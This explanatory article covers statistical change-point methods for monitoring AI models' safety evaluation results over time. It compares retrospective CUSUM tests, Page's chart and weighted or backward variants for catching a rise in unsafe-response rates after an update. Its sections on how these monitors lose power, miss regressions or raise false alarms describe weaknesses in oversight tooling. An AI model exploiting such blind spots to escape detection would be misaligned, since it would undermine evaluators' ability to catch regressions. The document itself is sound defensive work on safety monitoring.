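# How much history to use when testing AI models for safety regressions

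## What is measured, and what a change-point test does

A safety regression is a lasting rise in how often an AI model behaves unsafely after someone has changed the model or the system around it. To look for regressions, developers and outside evaluators test the model repeatedly with the same suite of prompts, either every night, after each training stage, or before each release. Some prompts are plain requests for dangerous help, and others are attempts to talk the model out of its rules. A scorer, usually a second model, labels each response safe or unsafe. One execution of the suite on one model is a run, and the share of prompts that draw an unsafe response is that run's violation rate. The violation rates in order of time form a series.

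Statisticians have long studied how to detect a shift in the level of such a series. Their methods, known as change-point tests, grew out of factory inspection in the 1950s, and the best-known family is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". These tests compare newer results with older ones, so anyone who uses them has to decide how many older results to include.

### The series and its noise

*SafeAnchor* (2026), a method for keeping a model safe while developers adapt it to one specialist domain after another, contains a small series of this kind. After each adaptation, the method reruns 200 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and compares the share of refusals with the initial share. If refusals have fallen by more than a set fraction, the model undergoes a short round of repair training. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends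 testing every update on two sets of prompts, one kept from version to version and one fresh. On the kept set, an evaluator can count the requests whose outcome differs between consecutive versions. *RADE* cautions that a nonzero count is not necessarily a failure, since an update may change outcomes for the better. Randomness alone can also make the count nonzero.

That randomness has several sources. If the prompts are fresh each time, some nights bring a harder batch than others. The model also samples each word from a probability distribution, so it can refuse a prompt one night and answer the same prompt the next. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely word, should remove this second source, but in practice some of it remains. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the remainder to server load. A server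 handles many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of rounded numbers. With rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

The noise is large enough to matter. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported an overall harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. The violation rate is therefore 1.24%, and the margin is almost a quarter of that.

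One example with fixed numbers will serve from here on. All its figures are worked arithmetic, not measurements from a real system. An evaluator draws 475 fresh prompts every night and puts them to a model whose true violation rate is 5%. The standard deviation of one night's rate is the square root of 0.05 × 0.95 / 475, which comes to exactly 0.01, or one percentage point. An unchanged model will therefore land between 4% and 6% on about two nights in three. Then the developer ships an update and the true rate goes to 6%. The shift size, written δ, is the change in the violation rate divided by the standard deviation of a single run, so here δ = 1. Ten post-update runs exist. (At 6% the standard deviation is a shade larger, 1.09 points, and the arithmetic ignores this.)

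If the rate of unsafe responses rises from 5% to 6%, one more prompt in a hundred gets an unsafe response. That is serious for a product with millions of users, but it is no bigger than the ordinary noise in a single night's results.

### Why a rate moves when it is not noise

The most obvious cause of a change in the rate is new weights, meaning a newly trained or retrained model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that, on the company's standard safety suite, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. The same document shows two ways a rate can change while the weights stay the same. Safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes every conversation, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also have the same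 weights but ship with different safeguards, so a suite that covers biology or cybersecurity could give different rates for the two products.

Faults in the serving system can also shift the results. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16% of requests to one model in its worst hour. A single instruction can also have an unforeseen effect. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a system-prompt line, meant to shorten answers, that was associated with a 3% drop on one evaluation. Both cases concern answer quality rather than safety, but a violation rate could change in the same way.

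The remaining cause is a change in the measurement itself. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) scored models with several automatic judges and warns that absolute rates from different judges are not interchangeable. If an evaluator switches judges partway through a series, the level may jump even though the model is the same. New prompts can have a similar effect, and evaluators do replace them. To keep up with new kinds of attack, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests before it assessed Claude Sonnet 5.

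A change-point test can establish that the level moved, but it can't identify the cause. A person then has to find out whether the model, the product or the judge was responsible, and only a shift caused by the model or the product counts as a regression.

### False alarms, power and delay

The simplest rule for the running example is to raise an alarm on any night when the rate exceeds 7%. If nothing has changed and the nightly rates follow a normal distribution, this rule raises a false alarm on about 2.3% of nights. The average run length is the mean number of runs until a monitor raises a false alarm when nothing has changed. For this rule, it is 1/0.023, or about 44 nights.

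After the update, the true rate is 6%, and a night's measured rate exceeds 7% about 16% of the time. The detection delay, the number of runs between a change and the alarm, averages about six. Power is the probability that a test detects a real regression, and over the ten post-update runs the 7% rule has a power of about 82%. Power means little without the false-alarm rate, and the same rule has about a 21% chance of raising at least one alarm over ten nights on which nothing has changed.

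Raising the threshold to 8% makes false alarms rare, with an average run length of about 740 nights, but it also raises the average delay to about 44 nights. A rule that tests each night separately has no good threshold for a shift this small, because one night provides only weak evidence and the rule does not carry it forward. CUSUM methods add up the evidence across nights.

### The retrospective CUSUM test

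Two different procedures share the name. The first is for a finished series. An analyst has *n* runs on file and wants to know whether the level changed anywhere among them. Franke, Hefter and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Quantile Computation for Brownian Bridge in Change-Point Analysis*, set out the basic model: the observations scatter around one mean up to some unknown point and around another mean afterwards. Write $S_k$ for the sum of the first *k* violation rates and σ for the standard deviation of one run. The statistic is

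$$T = \max_{1 \le k < n} \frac{\left| S_k - \frac{k}{n} S_n \right|}{\sigma \sqrt{n}}$$

If the level never changed, the first *k* runs should account for about *k*/*n* of the total. The numerator is the amount by which they miss that share. The analyst computes it for every possible split point *k* and keeps the largest. Because the search covers all splits, chance has many opportunities to produce a large value, and the critical value has to allow for that. At the 5% level Franke and colleagues give it as 1.358. In a long series without any change, the maximum exceeds 1.358 one time in twenty. (In a short series it does so a little less often, since there are fewer splits to search.)

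Kleiber (2017), in *Structural Change in (Economic) Time Series*, writes the same test in terms of residuals, the differences between each observation and the overall mean, and applies it to a century of measurements of the Nile at Aswan. The statistic crosses the 5% boundary. Kleiber then estimates the date of the break in a separate step, by fitting a mean to each side of every candidate date. The estimate is 1898, and Kleiber attributes the break to the Aswan dam. Retrospective analysis typically follows this order, with the data collected first, then tested for a change, then used to estimate when it happened.

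In the running example, suppose the analyst includes ten runs from before the update and the ten from after it, and that every run measures exactly the true rate. In percentage points, the first ten runs sum to 50 and all twenty sum to 110. At the split *k* = 10, half of the total is 55, so the numerator is |50 − 55| = 5. The denominator is 1 × √20, or 4.47. The result is 1.12, the largest value at any split, which is below the threshold of 1.358. In a real series, noise would sometimes push the maximum above the threshold, and the power of the test is how often that happens.

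As Franke and colleagues also note, that numerator always equals the difference between the mean before the split and the mean after it, multiplied by *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n*. Here the difference is one point and the multiplier is 10 × 10 / 20 = 5, so the numerator is 5. For a given *n*, the multiplier is largest when the split falls in the middle of the series and shrinks towards either end. The unweighted statistic is therefore best at detecting a change halfway through and weaker near the edges, where weighted versions of the test do better. A recent update with a long history behind it sits near the edge, which is why people worry that pooling more old results reduces power.

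### Page's CUSUM chart

The second procedure is for a series that is still growing. The British statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for the inspection of industrial output. After each run the evaluator converts the new violation rate into a standardised deviation $z_t$, the rate minus the baseline, divided by σ. The baseline is the violation rate against which new runs are compared. Then the evaluator updates a running score:

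$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

The score in Page's chart starts at zero, and the chart signals an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold *h*. At each step, the evaluator subtracts an allowance *k* so that ordinary noise does not accumulate. This differs from the *k* in the retrospective test, which marks a position in the series. JMP, a statistics program, sets the allowance by default to half the shift one wants to detect, which gives *k* = 0.5 in the running example.

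Suppose the first night after the update brings 31 violations among the 475 prompts. The rate is 6.53%, *z* is 1.53, and the score rises from 0 to 0 + 1.53 − 0.5 = 1.03. The second night brings 26 violations, a rate of 5.47%. This is above the baseline by less than the allowance, so the score falls slightly to 1.00. The third night brings 19 violations, exactly 4%. The sum would be 1.00 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the score resets to zero and the evidence from the first two nights is lost. If the model has really regressed, losing that evidence delays detection. But because the score can never fall below zero, months of irrelevant good results can't offset new evidence of a regression.

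Before the update, the score tends to drift down by half a unit a run, and the reset stops it from falling below zero. After the update, it drifts up by half a unit a run, so with *h* = 5 it needs about ten runs to reach the alarm, which is all the runs the example has. In return, false alarms are rare. An online textbook chapter, *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives an average run length of 465 for *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 on a chart that watches for both rises and falls. A chart that watches only for rises should go about twice as long without a false alarm, or about 930 runs, which is two and a half years of nightly testing. The one-night rule with an 8% threshold raised false alarms more often and needed about 44 nights to find the same regression.

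These figures assume the evaluator knows the baseline exactly. In practice, the baseline is estimated from earlier runs, and an error in that estimate affects every $z_t$.

### One look or many

The two procedures differ most in how they control false alarms. The retrospective test's 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test of a series whose length the analyst fixed beforehand. If a pipeline recomputes the statistic every night and stops at the first value above 1.358, each night adds another chance of a false alarm, and over a year the total probability will be far above 5%. Page's chart is built for nightly use and has no such percentage. It is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, even on an unchanged model, so the analyst has to decide how long it should run, on average, before that happens. The documentation of SAS, another statistics package, describes the usual method, which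 is to choose *k* and *h* so that the chart takes a long time to signal while the process is on target and a short time once it has shifted.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that deployed language models need this kind of sequential monitoring because prompts, users, retrieval sources and the models themselves keep changing after release. The evaluator's question is then whether the system's behavior has changed. The paper is a short discussion piece without experiments. It describes a general scheme (a score for each interaction, a statistic, and a threshold that limits false alarms) but does not specify how much of the past the statistic should use.

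When a safety pipeline has run ten times since a model update and perhaps several hundred times before it, someone has to decide how many of the earlier runs to include in the test. Some favour short windows, because a long stable past can make a retrospective CUSUM test miss a recent regression. Others favour long histories, because a baseline from a handful of nights is mostly noise. A third group would not search for the change at all, since the developer knows the date of the update and can compare the runs before and after it. A fourth group would use a running score such as Page's, which determines how far back to look without a fixed window, because some changes happen on dates that nobody has recorded.

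## The case for short windows: a long history can hide a recent regression

If an evaluator has a thousand nightly runs from before an update, using them all in the standard retrospective CUSUM test is a mistake, and a short calculation shows how big. The test uses *m* runs from before the update (the history) and *r* runs made since, so the series has *n* = *m* + *r* runs and the true split comes right after run *m*. The figures for the running example are again worked arithmetic.

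### Why the best history is twice the number of new runs

At the true split, the numerator of the statistic averages the size of the change times *mr*/(*m* + *r*), the multiplier from the previous section in new letters. Dividing by σ√(*m* + *r*) gives the mean of the statistic at that split:

$$\delta \cdot \frac{m\,r}{(m+r)^{1.5}}$$

With *r* fixed, increasing *m* helps at first because the extra runs give a more precise estimate of the mean before the update. But *mr*/(*m* + *r*) can never exceed *r*, while the denominator keeps growing with the square root of the series length. Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives 1/*m* = 1.5/(*m* + *r*), so the statistic's mean peaks at *m* = 2*r* and then falls. For very long histories it is close to δ*r*/√*m*, which goes to zero, while the critical value stays at 1.358.

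In the running example, *r* = 10 and δ = 1. The noise in the statistic at the true split has a standard deviation of √(*mr*)/(*m* + *r*), so we can use the normal distribution to calculate the chance that the statistic crosses the threshold there.

| History (*m* runs) | Mean at the true split | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 1.358 there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.12 | 0.50 | 32% |
| 20 | 1.22 | 0.47 | 38% |
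| 100 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 0.10 | practically nil |

These chances are lower bounds on the power, because noise can push a neighbouring split over the threshold even when the true split stays below it. With 1,000 old runs, this is the only realistic source of an alarm, so the test raises one not much more often than it would for an unchanged model, and the alarm will probably point to the wrong date.

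The same formula gives the number of post-update runs needed for an even chance of detection, which comes when the mean at the true split reaches 1.358. That takes 13 runs if the evaluator always keeps twice as many old runs as new ones, 18 with a fixed history of 100 runs, and 46 with a fixed history of 1,000. If the tests run nightly, an evaluator who uses all 1,000 old runs, nearly three years of results, waits about a month longer than one who leaves most of them out.

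Dai and She (2021), in *Location-Adaptive Change-Point Testing for Time Series*, derive the same two-to-one ratio for any method built on cumulative sums. They remark that equal halves do worse because they use fewer runs (32% versus 38% in the table). Their rule keeps all the runs if neither side of the split is more than twice as long as the other.

Asymptotic theory supports this. *A New Class of Change Point Test Statistics of Rényi Type* (Horváth, Miller and Rice, 2019) proves a necessary and sufficient condition for the unweighted test's probability of detecting a change to approach one as the series grows. For a shift of constant size, the number of observations on the shorter side of the change has to grow faster than √*n*, where *n* is the length of the series. *Power of Weighted Test Statistics for Structural Change in Time Series* (Dehling, Vuk and Wendler, 2023) shows that if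 it grows more slowly than √*n*, the test's power falls to the false-alarm rate. Both papers study changes near the start of a series, but with independent noise the results also apply to changes near the end, because reversing the series turns a late change into an early one.

### How much power simulated tests lose

The clearest published example is a simulation by Horváth and colleagues, who used series of 50, 200 and 500 observations. They placed the change after the fourth root of the length, rounded down, which is after 2, 3 and 4 observations. The power of the CUSUM test fell or stayed flat as the series grew, even though the number of observations before the change doubled from the shortest series to the longest. The design is extreme, since few evaluators would expect to learn much from two to four runs, but it isolates the effect of surplus data well.

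Dai and She found that an existing test, by Shao and Zhang, usually missed a late shift, but their result doesn't show whether the older data caused this. The test is self-normalised, meaning that it divides by a quantity computed from fluctuations within the series and so avoids a separate estimate of σ. In series of 500 correlated observations, it detected a shift of 1.0 in 99.8% of series when the shift came in the middle, but in only 6.8% when it came 95% of the way through. Moving the shift also cut the number of observations after it from 250 to 25, which would weaken any test. To find out whether old runs do harm, one has to keep the new runs fixed and vary how the test uses the old ones.

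Dai and She's own test allows that comparison. For every candidate split, it takes a window with twice as many runs on one side as on the other, computes the self-normalised statistic inside that window, and keeps the largest result. The threshold accounts for the search across windows. The window has a minimum length, 15% of the series in the version below, so that the test doesn't react to tiny windows. The test therefore applies the short-window approach without requiring the analyst to know the date of the change.

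The table shows the share of simulated series in which each method detected a change, based on 1,000 repetitions with 500 uncorrelated observations each. The "weighted" test keeps all the runs but gives more weight to splits near the ends, and it ignores candidate splits in the first and last 5% of the series.

| Runs after the change | Shift (δ) | All runs, unweighted | Two-to-one windows | All runs, weighted |
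|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 | 29.8% | 52.6% | 54.6% |
| 25 | 1 | 14.1% | 57.7% | 59.9% |
| 25 | 2 | 64.0% | 97.7% | 95.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 4.4% | 8.4% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 6.7% | 37.9% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 3 | 20.9% | 71.7% | 63.4% |

With 25 new runs and a shift of one standard deviation, leaving out most of the 475 old runs quadruples the power. This is the best simulation evidence for short windows, but the last column weakens it. The weighted test kept all 475 old runs and did just as well (the two-point gap is within sampling error), so keeping old runs evidently doesn't reduce power by itself.

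The row with ten new runs and δ = 1 is close to the running example with a history of 490. Neither remedy gets above 9%, partly because the true split falls in the outer 5%, which the weighted test excludes and where the location-adaptive test has to use a window of 65 old runs and 10 new ones. Methods of this kind are unlikely to detect a small regression in a long series only ten nights after an update.

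Dai and She also applied their test to the variability of daily returns on the NASDAQ share index from January 2018 to June 2020, extending the sample by ten trading days at a time. When the sample reached 201 days, the location-adaptive test found a change only eight days from the end, with a p-value below 0.001. The unweighted self-normalised test gave a p-value of 0.39 on the same data. The contrast is informative, but the p-values are too low because the procedure doesn't correct for repeated testing.

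### Reweighting the splits instead of discarding runs

The usual reply to the short-window argument, which follows from that last column, is that an analyst can correct the statistic without deleting any runs. The unweighted statistic misses a recent regression because its multiplier shrinks towards the ends of the series, and that shrinkage can be undone. The old runs themselves aren't misleading if they come from a comparable system, a condition discussed in a later section.

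The standard repair divides the statistic at each split *k* by a power of the split's position:

$$T_\gamma = \max_{1 \le k < n} \frac{\left| S_k - \frac{k}{n} S_n \right|}{\sigma \sqrt{n}\, \left( \frac{k}{n}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) \right)^{\gamma}}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 0.5$$

At γ = 0 this is the original test, and a larger γ gives more weight to splits near the ends. The mean at the true split becomes δ(*mr*)^(1−γ)/(*m* + *r*)^(1.5−2γ), and the same differentiation as before puts the best history at

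$$m = r \cdot \frac{1-\gamma}{0.5-\gamma}$$

That is 2*r* at γ = 0, 3.5*r* at γ = 0.3 and 6*r* at γ = 0.4. So the rule that the history should be twice the number of new runs holds only for the statistic with γ = 0.

Weighting also makes it much less harmful to use more history than the best length. For the one-sided test, which looks only for rises, Dehling and colleagues give simulated 5% critical values of 1.20 without weights and 2.31 at γ = 0.4. In the running example with 100 old runs, the unweighted statistic exceeds its critical value at the true split 12% of the time, and the weighted one does so 52% of the time. With 1,000 old runs, the figures are almost zero and 30%. When the split is central, weighting makes detection less likely. With ten old runs and ten new ones, it lowers the chance from 44% to 34%.

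Dehling and colleagues also find that the number of observations needed on the short side grows with the series length *n*, in proportion to √*n* for the unweighted test and to the sixth root of *n* for the weighted test at γ = 0.4. If the series becomes a hundred times longer, the unweighted test needs ten times as many new runs, and the weighted test needs a little more than twice as many.

The paper measured the weights' overall effect on power by simulating series of 1,000 independent observations, with small shifts of 0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations placed at every possible position. It compared each test with the highest power any test could reach if the analyst knew the date and size of the change beforehand. For the smallest shift, the unweighted test achieved 72.3% of that power, averaged over all positions. The best weighted version, at γ = 0.3, achieved 74.8%, while γ = 0.4 achieved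 71.5%, slightly worse than no weights. For the largest shift, the share rose steadily with γ, from 84.0% to 89.2%. These gains are modest, but an average over all positions is a poor guide for a pipeline in which the update is always recent, and heavier weights performed clearly better near the ends of the series.

### Full standardisation and trimming

Setting γ to one half divides the statistic at each split by its standard deviation. The statistic's mean at the true split becomes δ√(*mr*/(*m* + *r*)), which never falls as the history grows. With δ = 1 and ten new runs (*r* = 10), the mean is 2.58 for *m* = 20 and 3.15 for *m* = 1,000, just under its limit of √10 (about 3.16).

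The difficulty with this version is setting the critical value. Horváth and colleagues explain that its maximum grows without limit as the series gets longer, even when nothing has changed, so no constant threshold works for all lengths. A limit theorem by Darling and Erdős supplies thresholds that depend on *n*. At the 5% level the formula gives about 3.6 for 30 runs and 3.7 for 1,010. The threshold rises so slowly that the chance of crossing it at the true split still goes up with more history, from 15% at *m* = 20 to 29% at *m* = 1,000. Both figures are pessimistic because the theorem's thresholds are somewhat strict for short series. In principle, the chance would eventually fall with a long enough history, because the threshold keeps rising after the statistic's mean levels off, but no evaluator will run a safety suite often enough for that to matter.

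In 1993, the econometrician Donald Andrews proposed another solution, which is to leave the ends of the series out of the search. If the analyst considers only splits between, say, 15% and 85% of the way through the series, the fully standardised test again has a fixed critical value. But this can exclude the split at a recent update, which is the one the analyst needs to find. That split stays in the permitted range only if the new runs make up at least 15% of the series, so *m* can't exceed about 5.7*r*. With ten new runs, the analyst can use at most 56 old ones.

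Beyond that limit, the test loses power gradually, because the nearest permitted split still catches part of the change. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, simulated 200 observations with a shift of 0.8 standard deviations after 90% of them. A test with 15% trimming could not examine the true split but still detected the change 46.9% of the time. At its nearest permitted split, the later side held 20 new observations and only 10 old ones. In the running example with 1,000 old runs, by contrast, only ten of the roughly 150 runs on the later side would be new, and the mean of the statistic would drop from 3.15 to about 0.75.

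With a summary such as the median, trimming can make a test more likely to miss a large shift than a small one. When Dai and She tested for a change in the median ten observations before the end of a 500-observation series, their weighted and trimmed test detected a shift of 3 in 25.7% of series but a shift of 9 in only 4.6%. The location-adaptive test detected the larger shift in every series. An evaluator who uses medians to limit the effect of one bad night should check where the trimming limit falls.

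### Tests designed for the ends of the series

Otto and Breitung start from a different form of CUSUM, which uses recursive residuals. A recursive residual is the difference between a run's result and the mean of all earlier runs, slightly rescaled. Before the update, these residuals average zero. Afterwards, they average close to the size of the shift, and this average declines slowly as new runs enter the comparison mean. A sum that starts with the oldest run accumulates all the noise from before the update before it reaches the shifted residuals, whereas a backward sum starts with the newest run and adds the shifted residuals first. The test rejects stability if the backward sum crosses a boundary that rises with the number of runs added.

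In the simulation with 200 observations and a shift after 90% of them, the forward version detected only 5.8% of the changes, barely more than its false alarm rate, while the backward version detected 56.4%. When the shift came after 10% of the observations, the forward version detected 73.6% and the backward version 54.4%.

However, an evaluator who replaced the previous section's retrospective test would gain less than the rise from 5.8% to 56.4% suggests. Otto and Breitung point out that this test gives the same result whether its deviations from the overall mean are added forwards or backwards, because they sum to zero. By the formula at the start of this section, the test would cross its threshold at the true split in about 13% of these series, and its full power would be somewhat higher but still far below 56.4%.

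A very long history also slows the backward test, because its boundary grows with √*n*. In the running example with 1,000 old runs, the backward sum would need about 33 post-update runs to reach the boundary on average, compared with 46 for the ordinary test and 13 for the two-to-one window.

A variant called the stacked backward CUSUM repeats the backward search after every new observation, which makes it usable for nightly monitoring. Otto and Breitung gave it 200 training observations and compared it with the forward version for a shift of 0.8. When the shift came 100 observations into the monitoring period, the average delays were 27.6 observations for the stacked version and 46.4 for the forward one. When it came after 1,000, they were 81.1 and 254.9. Uneventful monitoring acts on the forward sum just as surplus history acts on the retrospective test. On daily American COVID-19 infections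 in 2020, the stacked version signalled the second and third waves between 2 and 16 days earlier. (Monitors that look back over a limited window attack the same problem, and the section on monitoring takes them up.)

Horváth and colleagues go further than any of the weights above by not shrinking differences near the ends at all. Their Rényi-type statistic is the largest difference between the mean before a split and the mean after it. To keep single observations from dominating, the search skips a few splits at each end. The recommended number is the natural logarithm of *n*, rounded down. For 1,010 runs that is 6, compared with about 150 under 15% trimming.

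The test statistic is the difference multiplied by the square root of the number of splits skipped and divided by σ, and its 5% threshold is about 2.49. In the running example, the statistic crosses this threshold at the true split about 48% of the time with 1,000 old runs, but only 13% of the time with 20. This is because the longer series makes the test skip six splits instead of three, which brings the cut closer to the ten new runs. In the paper's simulations, the test also did better when the cut fell near the true change. So the long history helps here partly because the skipping rule happens to suit *r*, and the search would exclude an update with only five new runs after it.

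Horváth and colleagues also applied the tests to real data, in a situation fairly similar to an evaluator's. They fitted a standard model of share returns to American bank stocks from January 2005 onwards and extended the sample day by day through the autumn of 2008. About 900 trading days preceded the bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers on 15 September. The Rényi-type test needed half a month of data after the bankruptcy to detect a break, and the ordinary CUSUM and Darling–Erdős tests needed roughly half a month more. A fourth test, also by Andrews, took the bankruptcy date as given and found no break in the period. Horváth and colleagues suspect that it gives too little weight to the end of the sample. One episode cannot settle which test is best, but it shows that a test can detect a large recent change despite 900 older observations.

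### When the regression inflates the estimate of noise

All these calculations treat σ as known. Many evaluators will estimate it from the same series, and then the regression itself raises the estimate. The ordinary variance around the overall mean comes out, on average, at about

$$\sigma^2 \left(1 + \delta^2 \frac{m r}{(m+r)^2}\right)$$

The extra term is largest when the series splits into equal halves. With ten old runs, ten new runs and δ = 1, the estimate of σ is 12% too high, and the chance of crossing the threshold at the true split drops from 32% to about 21%. With 20 old runs and still ten new ones, the chance drops from 38% to about 27%. With 1,000 old runs, the estimate of σ is 0.5% too high. This loss mainly affects the short, balanced windows that suit the unweighted test best.

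Correcting for correlated noise can make a regression much harder to detect. When one night's result resembles the next night's, the right measure of noise is the long-run variance, which adds the covariances between neighbouring runs to the ordinary variance. But after a regression, the old runs all lie below the overall mean and the new ones above it. This shift looks like strong correlation between neighbouring runs, so the estimated noise grows with the size of the regression.

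With ten old runs and ten new ones, as before, the routine might add the first three covariances with the common declining weights of ¾, ½ and ¼, each counted twice. If the estimate takes its expected value, the chance of crossing 1.358 at the true split is then about 8% for a shift of one standard deviation (δ = 1). It rises to about 13% at δ = 2 or 3, then falls to about 1% at δ = 10. The test would almost certainly miss that last shift, which in the running example is a jump in the violation rate from 5% to 15% and would be obvious on a plot.

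Statisticians call this non-monotonic power, because the power falls when the change gets bigger. Dai and She trace the finding to a 1999 paper by Timothy Vogelsang. They say the danger is greatest when the routine uses the data to choose how many covariances to include.

Self-normalisation was one response, but its first version also failed. Dai and She prove that when a series contains a single change of fixed size, the test statistic converges to 3, however large the change. Shao and Zhang fixed this by measuring the fluctuations separately on each side of the candidate split. Their version can still fail if the series contains two changes, which is one risk of a history that mixes model versions. Horváth and colleagues apply the same idea to their variance estimate, subtracting one mean from the data before each candidate split and another from the data after it.

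If a developer knows when the update shipped, a simpler remedy is to estimate σ only from earlier runs, which the regression can't have affected. But the estimate needs enough runs to be accurate. For independent, normally distributed results, its typical error is about 24% with ten runs, 16% with 20 and 7% with 100.

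## The case for long histories: a steadier baseline

Ten runs give a poor estimate of σ, and they give a poor estimate of the baseline too. The mean of *m* runs has a standard error of σ/√*m*. In the running example, where σ is one percentage point, that comes to 0.32 points with ten runs, 0.1 with 100 and 0.03 with 1,000. The regression itself is only one point, so a baseline from ten nights can easily be wrong by a third of the thing the evaluator is looking for. Supporters of long histories can concede that the unweighted CUSUM test loses power as old runs pile up, because other methods put the same runs to good use. (The figures for the running example are again worked arithmetic.)

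### With a fixed split, more history always helps

Suppose the analyst does not search for a change and simply compares the mean of the *r* runs since the update with the mean of the *m* runs before it. The difference has a variance of σ²(1/*m* + 1/*r*). Dividing the expected difference, δσ, by its standard error gives the signal:

$$\delta \sqrt{\frac{m\,r}{m+r}}$$

The fully standardised CUSUM statistic has the same mean at the true split. But when only one split is tested, the threshold for a two-sided test at the 5% level is 1.96 however long the series is. An extra old run reduces 1/*m* and changes nothing else, so the signal rises. With ten post-update runs and δ = 1, it rises as follows.

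| History (*m* runs) | Signal | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.24 | 61% |
| 20 | 2.58 | 73% |
| 40 | 2.83 | 81% |
| 100 | 3.02 | 85% |
| 1,000 | 3.15 | 88% |

The gains from a longer history shrink quickly because the new runs are also noisy, and more history doesn't reduce that noise. The signal cannot exceed δ√*r*, or 3.16 here. A history four times as long as the post-update series gives 89% of that maximum, whatever the value of *r*. Going from 40 old runs to 1,000 raises power by seven percentage points and takes 960 more nights. Keeping the 40 old runs and adding five more nights after the update would raise power to 91%.

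A short window also limits the signal. The formula treats *m* and *r* alike, so the signal can't exceed δ√*m* either, and 80% power requires a signal of about 2.8. An evaluator with 100 old runs reaches that level nine nights after the update, one with 20 needs 13 nights, and one with ten needs 37. With seven old runs or fewer, no number of new runs is enough.

These figures apply when σ is known. If the analyst has to estimate σ from ten old runs and ten new ones, using an ordinary two-sample t-test, power drops from 61% to 56%. With 1,000 old runs, the loss is negligible.

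A short history does not cause extra false alarms in this comparison. The standard error contains the term 1/*m*, so the difference needed to raise an alarm is larger when the baseline is uncertain. Page's chart has no such term, and using an estimated baseline in it carries a different kind of risk.

### What a wrong baseline does to Page's chart

In Page's chart, an error in the baseline pushes the score in the same direction every night. Suppose ten old runs happen to average 4.68% when the true rate is 5%. An unchanged model's rate then appears 0.32 standard deviations too high, which reduces the allowance for noise from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.18.

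The statistician David Siegmund derived an approximation that turns such an error into an average run length. Write *d* for the average change in the score per run, ignoring resets. For a chart that watches for rises, the mean number of runs until an alarm is about

$$\frac{e^{-2db} + 2db - 1}{2d^2}, \qquad b = h + 1.166$$

The constant 1.166 allows for the score overshooting the threshold *h* when it crosses. *On the Design of Control Charts with Guaranteed Conditional Performance* (Does, Goedhart and Woodall, 2020), a review of charts with estimated baselines, calls the approximation accurate. *Guaranteed Conditional Performance of Control Charts via Bootstrap Methods* (Gandy and Kvaløy, 2011) gives 2.84 as the threshold for an average run length of 100 when *k* = 0.5. For the same threshold, Siegmund's formula gives an average run length of just under 100.

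Here *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4, a slightly lower threshold than in the earlier example. If the baseline is exactly right, *d* is −0.5 on an unchanged model and the average run length is about 338. After a regression with δ = 1, *d* becomes +0.5, and the same formula gives a detection delay of 8.3 runs. The next table shows what happens when the baseline is one standard error off.

| History (*m* runs) | Average run length, baseline too low | Detection delay, baseline too high |
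|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 15.5 |
| 20 | 89 | 12.5 |
| 40 | 127 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 179 | 9.8 |
| 1,000 | 275 | 8.8 |
| Baseline exact | 338 | 8.3 |

About one history in six gives a baseline at least this much too low, and another one in six gives a baseline at least this much too high. With ten old runs, baselines this low cause a false alarm every 56 nights or more often, and baselines this high mean that the chart takes 15 nights or longer, on average, to find a regression it should find in eight. In roughly one ten-run history out of 18, the baseline is too low by more than the allowance of half a standard deviation. The score then no longer drifts down on an unchanged model, and false alarms come every 27 nights or sooner. If the baseline is too high by the same amount, the chart takes 27 nights or more to find a real regression.

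Errors in σ do similar damage. If σ is estimated from ten runs and comes out 24% too low, a typical error for that sample size, the average run length falls from 338 to about 70, even with an exact baseline. A typical underestimate from 100 runs lowers it to about 205. *Nonparametric Cusum Charts for Angular Data* (2017) cites a realistic example from a textbook by Hawkins and Olwell in which using an estimated variance made the true average run length differ from the intended one by two orders of magnitude.

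Averaging over many possible histories hides most of this. With ten old runs, a baseline one standard error too high raises the average run length to about 3,440. The mean of that and the low baseline's 56 is about 1,750, five times the intended value, yet an evaluator with the low baseline still faces a false alarm every eight weeks. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) also warns that estimated limits can make early false alarms more likely even where the average run length rises. When Gandy and Kvaløy chose the threshold to make the run length correct on average across histories, it moved slightly in the wrong direction, producing more charts with short run lengths.

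Estimation error harms other charts as well as CUSUM. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks an average in which older results count for less and less. Jones, Champ and Rigdon (2001), in *Performance Analysis of Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts When Parameters Are Estimated*, found that estimation can cause substantially more frequent false alarms and also make the chart less sensitive to real changes. A baseline that is too low makes the chart alarm too easily and so detect regressions sooner, but nobody knows in advance whether the estimate will be too low or too high.

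### How much history the control-chart literature asks for

Engineers call the history the Phase I sample and call the monitoring after it Phase II. Does and colleagues describe the standard advice for Phase I as 20 to 40 small groups of about five measurements each. In 1993 Charles Quesenberry argued that this was too little and recommended about 300 observations when results are not grouped, as with a nightly violation rate. He wanted a chart that behaves properly on average across users. Later researchers examined how much the run length differs from one user to the next, and by that standard even 300 observations were far too few. For charts that monitor variability, Does and colleagues report totals closer to several thousand.

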